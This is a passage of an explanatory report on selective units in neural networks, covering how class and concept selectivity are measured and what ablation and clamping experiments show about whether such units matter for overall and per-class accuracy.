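# Selective units that causally control what a neural network does

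## Units, selectivity and how a unit is removed or forced

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small elements called units, and the number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) until the network does its task well. What each unit responds to is a by-product of training that nobody chooses in advance. Even so, researchers repeatedly find selective units in trained networks, meaning units that respond mainly to one recognisable thing, such as trees, beds or the positive tone of a product review.

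Researchers disagree about whether selective units matter much to what a network does. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to how much the network's performance dropped without it. They warned that methods built on studying highly selective units "may be misleading". If they are right, much research has described units that a network could do without. If selective units do drive behaviour, people can use them to control it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a painting program that works this way. When the user adds or erases objects in a generated picture, the program switches sets of twenty units on or off. The experiments on the two sides differ in how they measure selectivity and how they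 interfere with units, so the definitions need some care.

### What counts as a unit

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit thus produces one number for each input to the network. The simplest network that Morcos and colleagues studied classified handwritten digits. It had two such layers between input and output, each with 128 units in the selectivity experiments.

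A convolutional layer, the standard component of networks for images, slides small filters across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and computes a weighted sum for each filter at each position. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel. Since the same weights produce every number in the grid, it makes sense to count the whole map as one unit, a single detector applied at many positions. The VGG-16 scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 has 512 units in its last convolutional layer, and each produces a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 numbers, per photograph.

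Image generators also contain convolutional units, but these are active before the image exists. The generator in a generative adversarial network, or GAN, is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It starts from a list of random numbers and builds an image layer by layer. A unit whose map is active where a lampshade will appear is therefore taking part in producing the lampshade, not detecting it.

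A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, updating a list of numbers, called its hidden state, that it carries from each step to the next. A unit here is one entry in that list, and its activation is the entry's value at a given step. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model with 4,096 of these units on Amazon product reviews. The model updates its state after every byte of text, which in English is roughly every character.

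A direction is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is a special case of one. Suppose three units have activations 5, 2 and 10. The weights (0, 1, 0) pick out the second unit and give 2, while the weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) mix the first and third and give 3 + 8 = 11. A network may represent its concepts with mixtures like this rather than with single units. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how often researchers have found units that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things, and how this has pushed the field towards studying directions. There is still a reason to single out individual units in layers that use a function like ReLU, because the function acts on each unit separately and not on mixtures of them.

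### Two measures of selectivity

Class selectivity concerns the answers that a classifier can give. Morcos and colleagues adapted their index from neuroscience. Take all the test images of one class, average the unit's activation over them (for a feature map, first average over the grid), and do the same for every other class. The highest of these averages is μ_max, and the mean over all the remaining classes is μ_−max. Then:

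class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

A unit whose activation averages 8 for images of cats and 1 for every other class scores (8 − 1)/(8 + 1) = 7/9, or 0.78. A unit with the same average for all classes scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the index stays between 0 and 1.

The index is crude because it ignores how strong a unit's output is overall. Averages of 0.08 and 0.01 also give 0.78, although the unit's output is a hundred times weaker. The index can also be high for a unit that responds equally to two classes. In a ten-class problem, a unit that averages 8 for both cats and dogs and 0 for everything else scores 0.80, slightly more than the cat unit above, because its response to dogs is averaged with the zeros for the other eight classes. Morcos and colleagues point out a different weakness,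 which is that a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low score. They therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, a statistic that takes this information into account.

Concept selectivity concerns things that a person can name, whether or not they are among the network's possible outputs. The scene classifier mentioned above sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Its classes include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane", yet one of its units picks out airplanes. Concept selectivity and class selectivity can differ greatly. For example, trees appear in many kinds of scene, and a tree unit that averaged 8 for half of the classes and 0 for the other half would have a class selectivity of only about 0.33.

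Network dissection, the standard way to score concept selectivity, compares two maps of the same image. The method comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues), and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes it at length.

To make the first map, the method takes the unit's activation grid, which is coarser than the image, and stretches it to full size by interpolation. It then keeps only the positions where the activation exceeds a high threshold. Zhou and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that only 0.5% of its activations across the whole dataset exceed it. In the 2020 work the figure was 1%.

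The second map marks where the concept is. Zhou and colleagues took it mostly from human annotations, in a collection of images with 1,197 labels. The 2020 work instead used a segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel with what it depicts. This works on images nobody has annotated, including generated ones, but it introduces errors because the segmentation model is far from perfect at outlining objects.

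The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both maps divided by the number in at least one of them, counted over the whole dataset. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels and trees cover 400 of them. The unit's top 1% is 100 pixels, of which 60 fall on trees. The union is 100 + 400 − 60 = 440 pixels, so the IoU is 60/440, or about 0.14. Even if all 100 active pixels had fallen on trees, the IoU would have been only 100/400 = 0.25, because the unit's map covers 1% of the pixels and trees cover 4%.

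A unit can distinguish its concept well despite a low IoU score. Zhou and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept once its IoU passes 0.04, and the selected examples on the *Network Dissection* project page range from about 0.06 to 0.29. The airplane unit scores 0.09, but Bau and colleagues found that a simple threshold on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, on images not used to train the network. A unit can also score low because the concept it tracks is missing from the list of concepts tested.

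Zhou and colleagues also used dissection to check whether single units are worth studying. They replaced the units of a layer with random mixtures of those units, which in effect rotated the axes of the layer's activation space. A rotation loses no information, and the layer remained just as good for telling images apart, but the larger the rotation, the fewer matches they found with human concepts. So in these image networks, concepts tended to line up with individual units more than with random directions.

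### Ablation and clamping

Researchers can compute all of these scores without intervening in the network. To find out what a unit does, they change its activation while the network runs.

Ablation removes a unit's influence by fixing its activation at a value that doesn't depend on the input. The weights stay the same and the network is not retrained, so the other units can't learn to replace the ablated one. If they already carry the same information, they may still make up for its loss, which this report calls compensation.

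Zero ablation fixes a unit's activation at 0, usually at every position in the grid if the unit is a feature map. Mean ablation fixes it at the unit's average over some dataset, so that later layers receive a typical value. With ten equally common classes, the cat unit from before has an overall mean of (8 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.7. Zero ablation lowers its activation by an average of 8 on cat images and 1 on other images. Mean ablation lowers it by an average of 6.3 on cat images and raises it by 0.7 on the others. Both methods remove the difference between cats and the other classes, but later layers receive 0 under zero ablation and 1.7 under mean ablation. Morcos and colleagues found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in their tests, and used zero ablation throughout.

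Clamping a unit means holding its activation at a chosen value. Ablation is the case in which that value represents the unit's absence. The usual reason to clamp at another value is to force the unit on. Radford and colleagues held one unit of their language model at +1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote reviews. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) set units in an image generator to a constant that they had worked out for each kind of object. They could do this at selected positions in the grid, to try to put a tree in one part of a picture, for example.

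### Predicting an output and causing it

A unit can predict an output perfectly without affecting it. For example, a unit could be active whenever a picture contains trees, while all later layers give it a weight of zero. Its IoU for trees could be as high as the threshold allows, but ablating it would change nothing. In a more realistic case, an earlier part of the network may feed both the unit and the output, so that they rise and fall together even though the unit has no path to the output.

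Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observational measures, such as class selectivity and IoU, can show that two things go together. Showing that changing one changes the other requires an intervention, such as ablation or clamping.

A unit can be a necessary or a sufficient cause of an output. It is necessary if the output fails without it, which ablation tests, and sufficient if forcing it on produces the output, which clamping tests. Neither property implies the other. Suppose units A and B each output 0 or 1, and a network draws a tree whenever their sum is at least 1. Forcing A on always produces a tree, so A is sufficient, but it isn't necessary, because ablating it changes nothing when B is active. If the network instead requires a sum of 2, ablating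 A prevents every tree, but forcing A on produces one only when B is also active, so A is necessary but not sufficient.

In their work on generators, Bau and colleagues say that a set of units causes an object if forcing the units on makes the object appear and ablating them makes it disappear. They test sets because, in their experience, objects tend to depend on more than one unit. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for necessity. They treat it as a claim that the output for a particular input would have been different without the unit, which an average over many inputs does not establish. Most ablation experiments report averages, so they support necessity only in a looser sense.

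The effect of ablation also depends on which output is measured. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines a small classifier for AI-written text whose inputs are the activations of 9,216 neurons in BERT, an older language model. Mean ablation of the 53 to 92 neurons that looked most useful lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators studied. This was within the noise of ablating neurons at random, and the paper's explanation is that the thousands of remaining neurons compensated. For the sixth generator, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 1.06 points, well outside the noise.

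## Evidence that selective units matter little for overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three image classifiers and found that, in all three, ablating a highly selective unit did not usually do more harm than ablating an unselective one. If the networks depended heavily on selective units, ablating those units should usually have done more harm.

### Ablating one unit at a time

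The smallest of the three networks was the digit classifier described above, trained on the MNIST dataset. The second had 11 convolutional layers and sorted small colour photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its layers widened from 64 feature maps near the input to 512 near the output, for a total of 2,816. The third, a 50-layer ResNet, sorted photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes. A ResNet has shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer.

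Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much each ablation changed the network's loss on the test images. Loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, and for a classifier it rises as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. It is more sensitive than accuracy because an ablation can make the network less confident without changing any of its answers.

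They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each unit's class selectivity with the change in loss when it was ablated. This statistic ranks the units by selectivity and by change in loss, then compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

On MNIST, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, so one ranking accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). Many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the selective feature maps tended to be less important. On ImageNet, ablating highly selective maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

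Depth strongly affects the CIFAR-10 correlation. When Morcos and colleagues calculated it for each layer separately, the early layers accounted for nearly all of the negative relationship, and the later layers showed none. Selectivity also rose with depth, while the damage from ablation fell. Together these trends lower the correlation across the whole network, whatever the relationship within each layer.

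In general, mutual information was also a poor guide to a unit's importance, though the two were somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

Morcos and colleagues also checked indirectly whether selective feature maps are more important. Engineers who prune networks, shrinking them by deleting units, had found that feature maps with larger filter weights tend to do more damage when removed. If selectivity tracked importance, selective maps should have larger weights. Selectivity and weight size were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network. This check depends on how well weight size indicates importance. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports that it is a weak indicator in networks with barely enough units for their task, and a better one in networks with units to spare.

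### From the correlations to the warning

Two other results in the same paper suggested that the correlations were part of a larger pattern, in which networks that generalise well depend less on any particular unit. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images whose labels they had shuffled, so the networks could succeed only by memorising each image's label. As they ablated more and more units in random order, accuracy on the training images fell faster in these networks than in networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with their true labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

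Batch normalization is a common training technique that rescales activations across each batch of examples to keep them in a standard range. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it withstood ablation much better than networks trained without it. Their feature maps were also much less class-selective, although on average they carried more mutual information about the class.

Morcos and colleagues concluded from these results that selective units may be unnecessary for good performance, or even harmful, and that methods that focus on them may be misleading. All of these claims go beyond what was measured, some further than others.

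The claim that selective units may be unnecessary is the closest to the data, but a correlation near zero means only that selective units matter about as much as unselective ones. In these networks, that was usually very little. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review by Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) later the same year, reported that most units had little impact on accuracy and that the critical ones were as likely to respond ambiguously as to be clearly tuned. That is a good reason not to study selective units first, but it doesn't establish that a network could lose all of them without losing accuracy, because Morcos and colleagues removed them one at a time.

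The suggestion that selectivity is harmful is more speculative. It relies on batch normalization, which improves networks and lowers selectivity but also changes much else about training. The negative correlation between selectivity and importance on CIFAR-10 doesn't show harm either, because it means that more selective maps tend to matter less, and they could still contribute something. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, later tested the idea more directly by penalizing selectivity during training.

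Whether studying selective units is misleading depends on the kind of selectivity. Morcos and colleagues measured only class selectivity and noted that, "as we have not measured feature selectivity", it was unclear whether their result would also hold for units that respond to particular features, such as trees or airplanes.

### Removing many units in order

Ablating units one at a time can hide their importance, because other units may compensate. If two units can stand in for each other, both will look unimportant, although ablating the pair might severely reduce accuracy.

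For this reason, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ablated units cumulatively. They ranked the units by some measure, removed them starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and compared how quickly errors accumulated against removal in random order. They later retitled the paper after this method, "information-ordered cumulative ablation".

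Their networks were small and fully connected. Those for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and those for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. The results are averages over 50 trained copies of each network for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 35 for CIFAR-10.

To measure selectivity they reduced each unit's activation to two states, which for a ReLU unit means zero or above zero. Writing T for the state and Y for the class, they defined

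KL selectivity = max over classes y of D_KL( P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T) )

Here P(T) is the distribution of the unit's states over all images, and P(T | Y = y) is the distribution over images of class y. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. KL selectivity is the largest divergence for any class, while mutual information is the average over all classes. In a problem with ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for every cat and for nothing else has a KL selectivity of log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, but a mutual information of only 0.47 bits. It is more selective but less informative than a unit that is on for exactly five of the classes, which scores 1 bit on both measures.

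When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, they broadly confirmed the 2018 result. Removing the units with the least mutual information did more harm than removing units at random. The effect was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in those trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. KL selectivity was a slightly better guide to importance, but not consistently across datasets.

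They traced this to differences between layers. Units in the second hidden layer scored higher than those in the first, so ranking all units together put first-layer units at the bottom, and removing the lowest-ranked units emptied the first layer. First-layer units extract general features that the second layer combines into more class-specific ones, so the network failed without them.

Within a single layer, the relationship changed sign. In networks with ReLU units, removing a layer's most selective or most informative units generally did more harm than removing units at random, and removing the least selective units did less. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, where removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity was also worse than random removal.

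This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose three units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and ablating them raises the loss by 5, 6 and 7 respectively. Three units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and ablating them raises the loss by 1, 2 and 3. The rank correlation is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six units. *Shannon observables* (2025) describes the same problem with another measure. When all the layers of small MNIST classifiers were pooled, correlations between weight size and the damage from ablation mostly reflected differences of scale between layers.

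Cumulative removal also showed how much redundancy there was. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth layer, 100 of the highest-ranked units were enough for full performance, yet Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify, so any one of those 250 would have looked dispensable if removed alone.

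Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, later interpreted this work as suggesting that selectivity is "mildly beneficial". That seems fair for the networks studied, but Simpson's paradox can't explain everything that Morcos and colleagues found, because they also analyzed layers separately and saw a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. Batch normalization may explain some of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

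A score computed for one unit at a time can also miss information that units carry in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on/off units and two classes, where the class is A if exactly one unit is on and B otherwise. Each unit alone can have a selectivity of zero and give no information about the class, even though the two units together determine it.

### Larger image classifiers

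Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, repeated the single-unit experiment on two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19. They focused on two 4,096-unit fully connected layers near the output of each network and measured loss on 5,000 images that the networks already recognised well.

Selectivity and importance were negatively correlated in all four layers, with correlations of −0.43 and −0.09 in the two AlexNet layers and −0.32 and −0.10 in the two VGG-19 layers. Each correlation comes from a single layer, so pooling layers can't explain it, and batch normalization can't explain the VGG-19 results because that network doesn't use it. Ablating some of the selective units even lowered the loss slightly.

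The effects behind these correlations are very small. The median ablation raised the loss by between 0.02% and 0.07%, depending on the layer. The "non-selective" units were also fairly selective by ordinary standards. The median selectivity in the AlexNet layers was about 0.90, and the unit that Kanda and colleagues chose to illustrate a non-selective response scored 0.71. With 1,000 classes, even a unit that responds equally to 50 of them and not at all to the rest scores 0.91. So the comparison is between units that respond to a few classes and units that respond to many, and it would be surprising if removing the first kind did more damage to overall performance across all 1,000.

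When Kanda and colleagues ablated many units at once and varied the mix of more and less selective units that remained, networks with both kinds performed better than networks with only the more selective half or only the less selective half. A single-unit ranking would not have predicted this result, and Kanda and colleagues did not conclude that selective units are useless.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) ran a larger cumulative test in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ten copies of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and progressively ablated feature maps, either starting with the most class-selective or in random order. In the first three of the network's four successive groups of layers, ablating the most selective maps first did less damage than ablating maps at random. In the last group it did more. Morcos and colleagues, ablating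 one map at a time in the same kind of network, had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in the later layers. Redundancy among the late selective maps would explain why their importance is visible only when many are ablated together.

Ranadive and colleagues also asked why the earlier layers contain selective units if the network can do without them. They found that selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the training data, then soon fell in the first three groups of layers while staying high in the last. Ablating selective maps was also more damaging early in training than later, most clearly in the third group. They interpret these units as left over from a phase in which the network relied on crude shortcuts, with early layers already predicting the class. Even during that phase, random ablation in the first three groups did more harm than selective ablation.

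### Newer networks and other tasks

Recent studies of transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models, have tended to define selectivity differently and measure something other than classification accuracy, instead of repeating the original correlation analysis.

The most similar study is *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026), which examined a vision transformer that fills in hidden patches of radar images. These images contain a grainy noise called speckle. Of the network's 36,864 units of the kind they examined, 36 responded selectively to speckle under the experiment's conditions. To test whether these units were responsible for the damage that speckle does, they ran the network on a noisy image while setting the 36 units to their activations on a clean one.

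Setting the speckle units to their clean values made the reconstruction slightly worse, by 2.5% of the quality lost to the noise. Setting 64 other units in an early layer to their clean values recovered 44.1% of the lost quality. Singh and Krishna had chosen these 64 units by estimating how much each one's activation affected the reconstruction score, and then tested them on new scenes. When they also held the speckle units at their noisy values, 96.5% of the gain remained.

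The input a unit responded to most strongly was again a poor guide to the unit's usefulness, this time with a form of concept selectivity. But speckle is a special case because it is noise. Detecting noise may be useful to a network even if the network doesn't use the detectors to rebuild the scene, and a unit that responds to trees could well play a different part in drawing or recognising trees.

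Some evidence from language models suggests that selective units do matter for overall performance. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied "Rosetta Neurons", units whose activity pattern recurs in separately trained models. These units are more selective on average than the rest, and the gap widens as models grow. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, they set 2,672 Rosetta Neurons to zero, about 7% of the units they considered, and the model became sharply worse at predicting text. Setting other units to zero, matched in number layer by layer, did far less damage.

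Their theory of why this happens gives a reason to expect selectivity and importance to go together. A language model has more features to represent than it has units, so most features must share. Dravid and colleagues assume that the importance of features falls off with their rank r as r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and that a network has a limited budget for keeping features apart. The best way to spend the budget gives the feature of rank r an isolation of

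s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

up to a cut-off rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Isolation is the share of a unit's variation that comes from its main feature, divided by the share that comes from everything else. With β = 2 and r₀ = 100, the tenth most important feature has an isolation of 99 and dominates its unit, while the fiftieth has an isolation of 3. On this account the most selective units carry the features that matter most for prediction.

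The ablation fits the theory but doesn't isolate selectivity as the cause. Dravid and colleagues picked the units because they recur across models, and such units could be important for reasons other than selectivity. They also removed thousands of units together, so the result doesn't directly measure how much any single unit matters.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports a strong effect from switching off a far smaller set of units, just 28, or about 0.006% of a language model's total. Performance fell by 17.8% when the researchers chose the units whose estimated impact differed most between examples of a target task and random text. It hardly changed when they chose units with a high average impact across inputs, or 28 units at random. But they ranked units by how specific their influence was, rather than by how specific their activity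 was, as the class selectivity index does.

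## Removing one unit from an image classifier and scoring each class

The image-classifier studies described so far measured how removing a unit affected performance over all the classes together. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated one unit at a time from a convolutional neural network (CNN), as Morcos and colleagues had, but recorded the network's accuracy on each class separately. Removing a unit hardly changed overall accuracy, in agreement with the earlier work, but for many units it greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes.

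Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet18 from scratch on two datasets, ImageNet (1.2 million training images in 1,000 object classes) and Places (1.6 million training photographs of 365 kinds of scene). They ablated one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then tested the network on held-out images, 50 per class for ImageNet and 200 per class for Places. The overall accuracy drop is the fall in accuracy over all these images, and a class's accuracy drop is the fall on that class's images. Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops.

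### Beds, waterfalls and wheels

In the AlexNet trained on Places, unit 115 of conv5, the last of the five convolutional layers, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With 200 test images per class, the network recognised 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms. Like the airplane unit described earlier, this unit is selective for an object rather than a scene class, and it matters for recognising scenes that beds help identify.

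Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls had a larger effect. Accuracy on the waterfall class fell by 50 percentage points, or 100 of its 200 images, and accuracy on the fountain and hot spring classes also fell. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most for classes in which wheels are an important part of the object.

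For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. In the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, however, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Each removal slightly raised accuracy on a few classes, but Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between those classes and the removed unit.

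Accuracy can drop sharply even if the network still has other ways of detecting beds. The network was right only about half the time before the unit was removed, and some Places classes, such as bedrooms and youth hostels, look much alike. When two such classes have nearly equal scores, losing one piece of evidence can change the answer.

### Which units matter most to a class

Ablating one unit of a Places network produces 365 class accuracy drops. Zhou and colleagues summarised them by the largest, which they called the maximum class accuracy drop:

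maximum class accuracy drop of unit i = max over classes k of (accuracy on k with the intact network − accuracy on k without unit i)

They then checked how well four properties of a unit predicted it:

- class selectivity, as Morcos and colleagues defined it
- class correlation, the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability that the network gives to a class
- concept alignment, the unit's best IoU score from network dissection
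- the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights

Their plots show drops as negative numbers, so the printed correlations have the opposite sign from what a reader might expect. Removing a more class-selective unit tended to do less damage to overall accuracy and more damage to the worst-hit class. Class correlation and concept alignment gave the same pattern, although concept alignment was more weakly linked to the maximum class drop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this link is weaker because units aligned with a concept spread their contribution over many classes, as one would expect of a unit for something as common as trees.

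Their correlations cover all the units in the AlexNet trained on Places, so they may partly reflect differences between layers. The pooled rankings of Amjad and colleagues had the same problem.

Of the four properties, only the L1 norm correlated positively with damage on both measures. This link may not hold for individual weights. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) set single weights to zero, which removes one connection rather than a whole unit. The largest 10% of weights and the 10% with the most effect on accuracy overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

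The size of a unit's output, which the selectivity index ignores, probably matters too. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) criticise both Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues for relying on selectivity alone. They removed units in groups, and performance on a class fell most when the group was both selective for that class and strongly active.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a unit's properties predict which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights. They then trained a logistic regression classifier to make this prediction for the conv5 units in three of the copies, using each unit's full list of scores, such as its selectivity for each of the 365 classes, and tested it on the other two copies.

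| Scores given to the classifier | Worst-hit class predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Concept alignment | 38.67% |
| Class correlation | 38.28% |
| Class selectivity | 38.08% |
| Average of all three predictions | 39.06% |

A random guess among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. If many units mainly affect the same few classes, always guessing the most common answer would score higher, so 0.3% is a low baseline. Even a perfect understanding of the network would not give 100% accuracy, because some units barely affect any class, and which class is harmed most by removing one of them is largely chance.

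The differences between the rows are negligible. Conv5 has 256 units, so the test covered 512, and the best and worst rows differ by five units. Concept alignment did as well as the two class-based measures even though its labels are mostly things like beds rather than the network's own classes. The classifier could learn from the three training copies which scenes a bed unit tends to matter for. The test uses a single layer, so differences between layers can't explain this result.

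### How much of the largest drop is luck

The maximum class accuracy drop would be above zero even if units had nothing to do with particular classes. Any ablation slightly changes the network's answers, and accuracy is bound to fall for at least one of the 365 classes.

Suppose that removing a unit changes the answers for 1% of the test images from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right, regardless of class. Overall accuracy stays the same. Each of the 365 Places classes has 200 test images, so on average it loses 2 correct answers and gains 2. By chance, though, the class with the largest drop will typically have a net loss of about 6 correct answers, or 3 percentage points. If five times as many answers change, the largest drop is about 7 points. Chance drops are larger on ImageNet because it has more classes and fewer test images in each. If 1% of answers changed in each direction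 there, the class with the largest drop would lose about 4 of its 50 images, or 8 points.

Chance variation of this size can't explain the loss of 100 correctly classified waterfall images, or why the classes that lose accuracy match the images that activate the unit. But it could account for a good part of a 10-point drop, so the count of units that cause larger drops needs a control.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's axes at random, much as Bau and colleagues had done in *Network Dissection*, set one rotated coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. The rotation itself loses no information, so any change in accuracy comes from removing that direction.

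The three units in the earlier example have activations 5, 2 and 10, so their value along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Removing this direction subtracts 11 × 0.6 = 6.6 from the first unit and 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 from the third, leaving −1.6, 2 and 1.2. In a layer with hundreds of units, removing a random direction usually changes nearly all of them by a small amount.

Chance inflates the maximum class drop for random directions just as it does for units. Zhou and colleagues compared the two in conv5 of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet18. In both networks, removing units produced larger maximum class drops than removing random directions. Removing units also reduced overall accuracy slightly more, but the difference was so small that they magnified the scale a thousandfold to show it.

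This is good evidence that information about particular classes is concentrated in individual units more than luck would explain. However, the amount of luck depends on how many answers an ablation changes. If removing a random direction changes fewer answers than removing a unit, the control underestimates how much of the units' drops is due to luck. The control also compares units only with random mixtures, so some chosen mixture could matter more to a class than any single unit does.

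### Training methods that spread class information

How much a class depends on one unit also varies with how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues compared their standard AlexNet for Places, which used dropout only in its fully connected layers, with two variants. One had batch normalization in all five convolutional layers and reached similar accuracy. The other had dropout on conv5, with a random half of the units off at any time, and its accuracy was 2% lower.

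Batch normalization reduced the maximum class drops in all the convolutional layers. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues, who found lower class selectivity in networks trained with batch normalization.

Dropout on conv5 reduced the drops much further for every unit in that layer, and network dissection found far fewer units there that matched a human concept. This makes sense, because a network trained with half of a layer missing at each step would often fail to recognise bedrooms if a single unit held the evidence for them. The maximum class drops increased in conv4, the layer before. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as compensation, with class-specific information moving to a layer where dropout did not penalise it.

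So a small drop in a class's score can reflect the training method as much as the task, and no single figure, such as "more than half of the units", describes image classifiers in general.

### Other classifiers scored by class

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, scored each digit separately in a very small MNIST network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and an accuracy of 94.6%. First-layer units differed widely in what they affected.

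| Unit removed | Overall accuracy drop (points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose over 80 points each; 6 and 8 lose about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Some styles of 1, 6 and 9 suffer |
| 19 | 11.6 | 1 suffers far more than any other digit |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

With only 20 units in the layer, removing one can greatly reduce overall accuracy, which did not happen in AlexNet. Removing units that many digits depended on reduced it most. Unit 19 is the easiest to interpret because mainly one digit depends on it, but Meyes and colleagues point out that it was no more important overall than other units. They chose these units as illustrations and used ablation, not response selectivity, to measure which digits depended on each one, so their results don't directly test whether selectivity predicts a drop in a class's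 accuracy.

They also found that overall accuracy tended to depend more on units whose incoming weights had departed further from their random starting distribution during training.

Kanda and colleagues also scored by class the units they had found to be harmful overall. In the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, 597 units were more selective than the median and lowered the total loss when removed. Removing one of them typically raised the loss on the category it preferred and lowered the loss on the others. The lower loss on the other categories was expected, because Kanda and colleagues had picked units whose removal lowered the total, so the new finding is the higher loss on the preferred category. They saw the same pattern for 621 units in VGG-19.

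These effects were tiny. On the paper's scale of relative change in loss, the median was a rise of 0.000196 for the preferred category and a fall of 0.000138 for the rest. The effects were probably small partly because the layer is large and networks of this type are normally trained with dropout in their fully connected layers, which spreads class information across units. The choice of test images probably contributed too, since the networks recognised them well and few classifications were close enough for an ablation to change.

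### Class-selective units during training

All of these experiments examined networks that had finished training. Ranadive and colleagues, whose ablations suggested that most class-selective units in a ResNet-50 are left over from early training, also studied how those units arise and whether the network needs them to learn.

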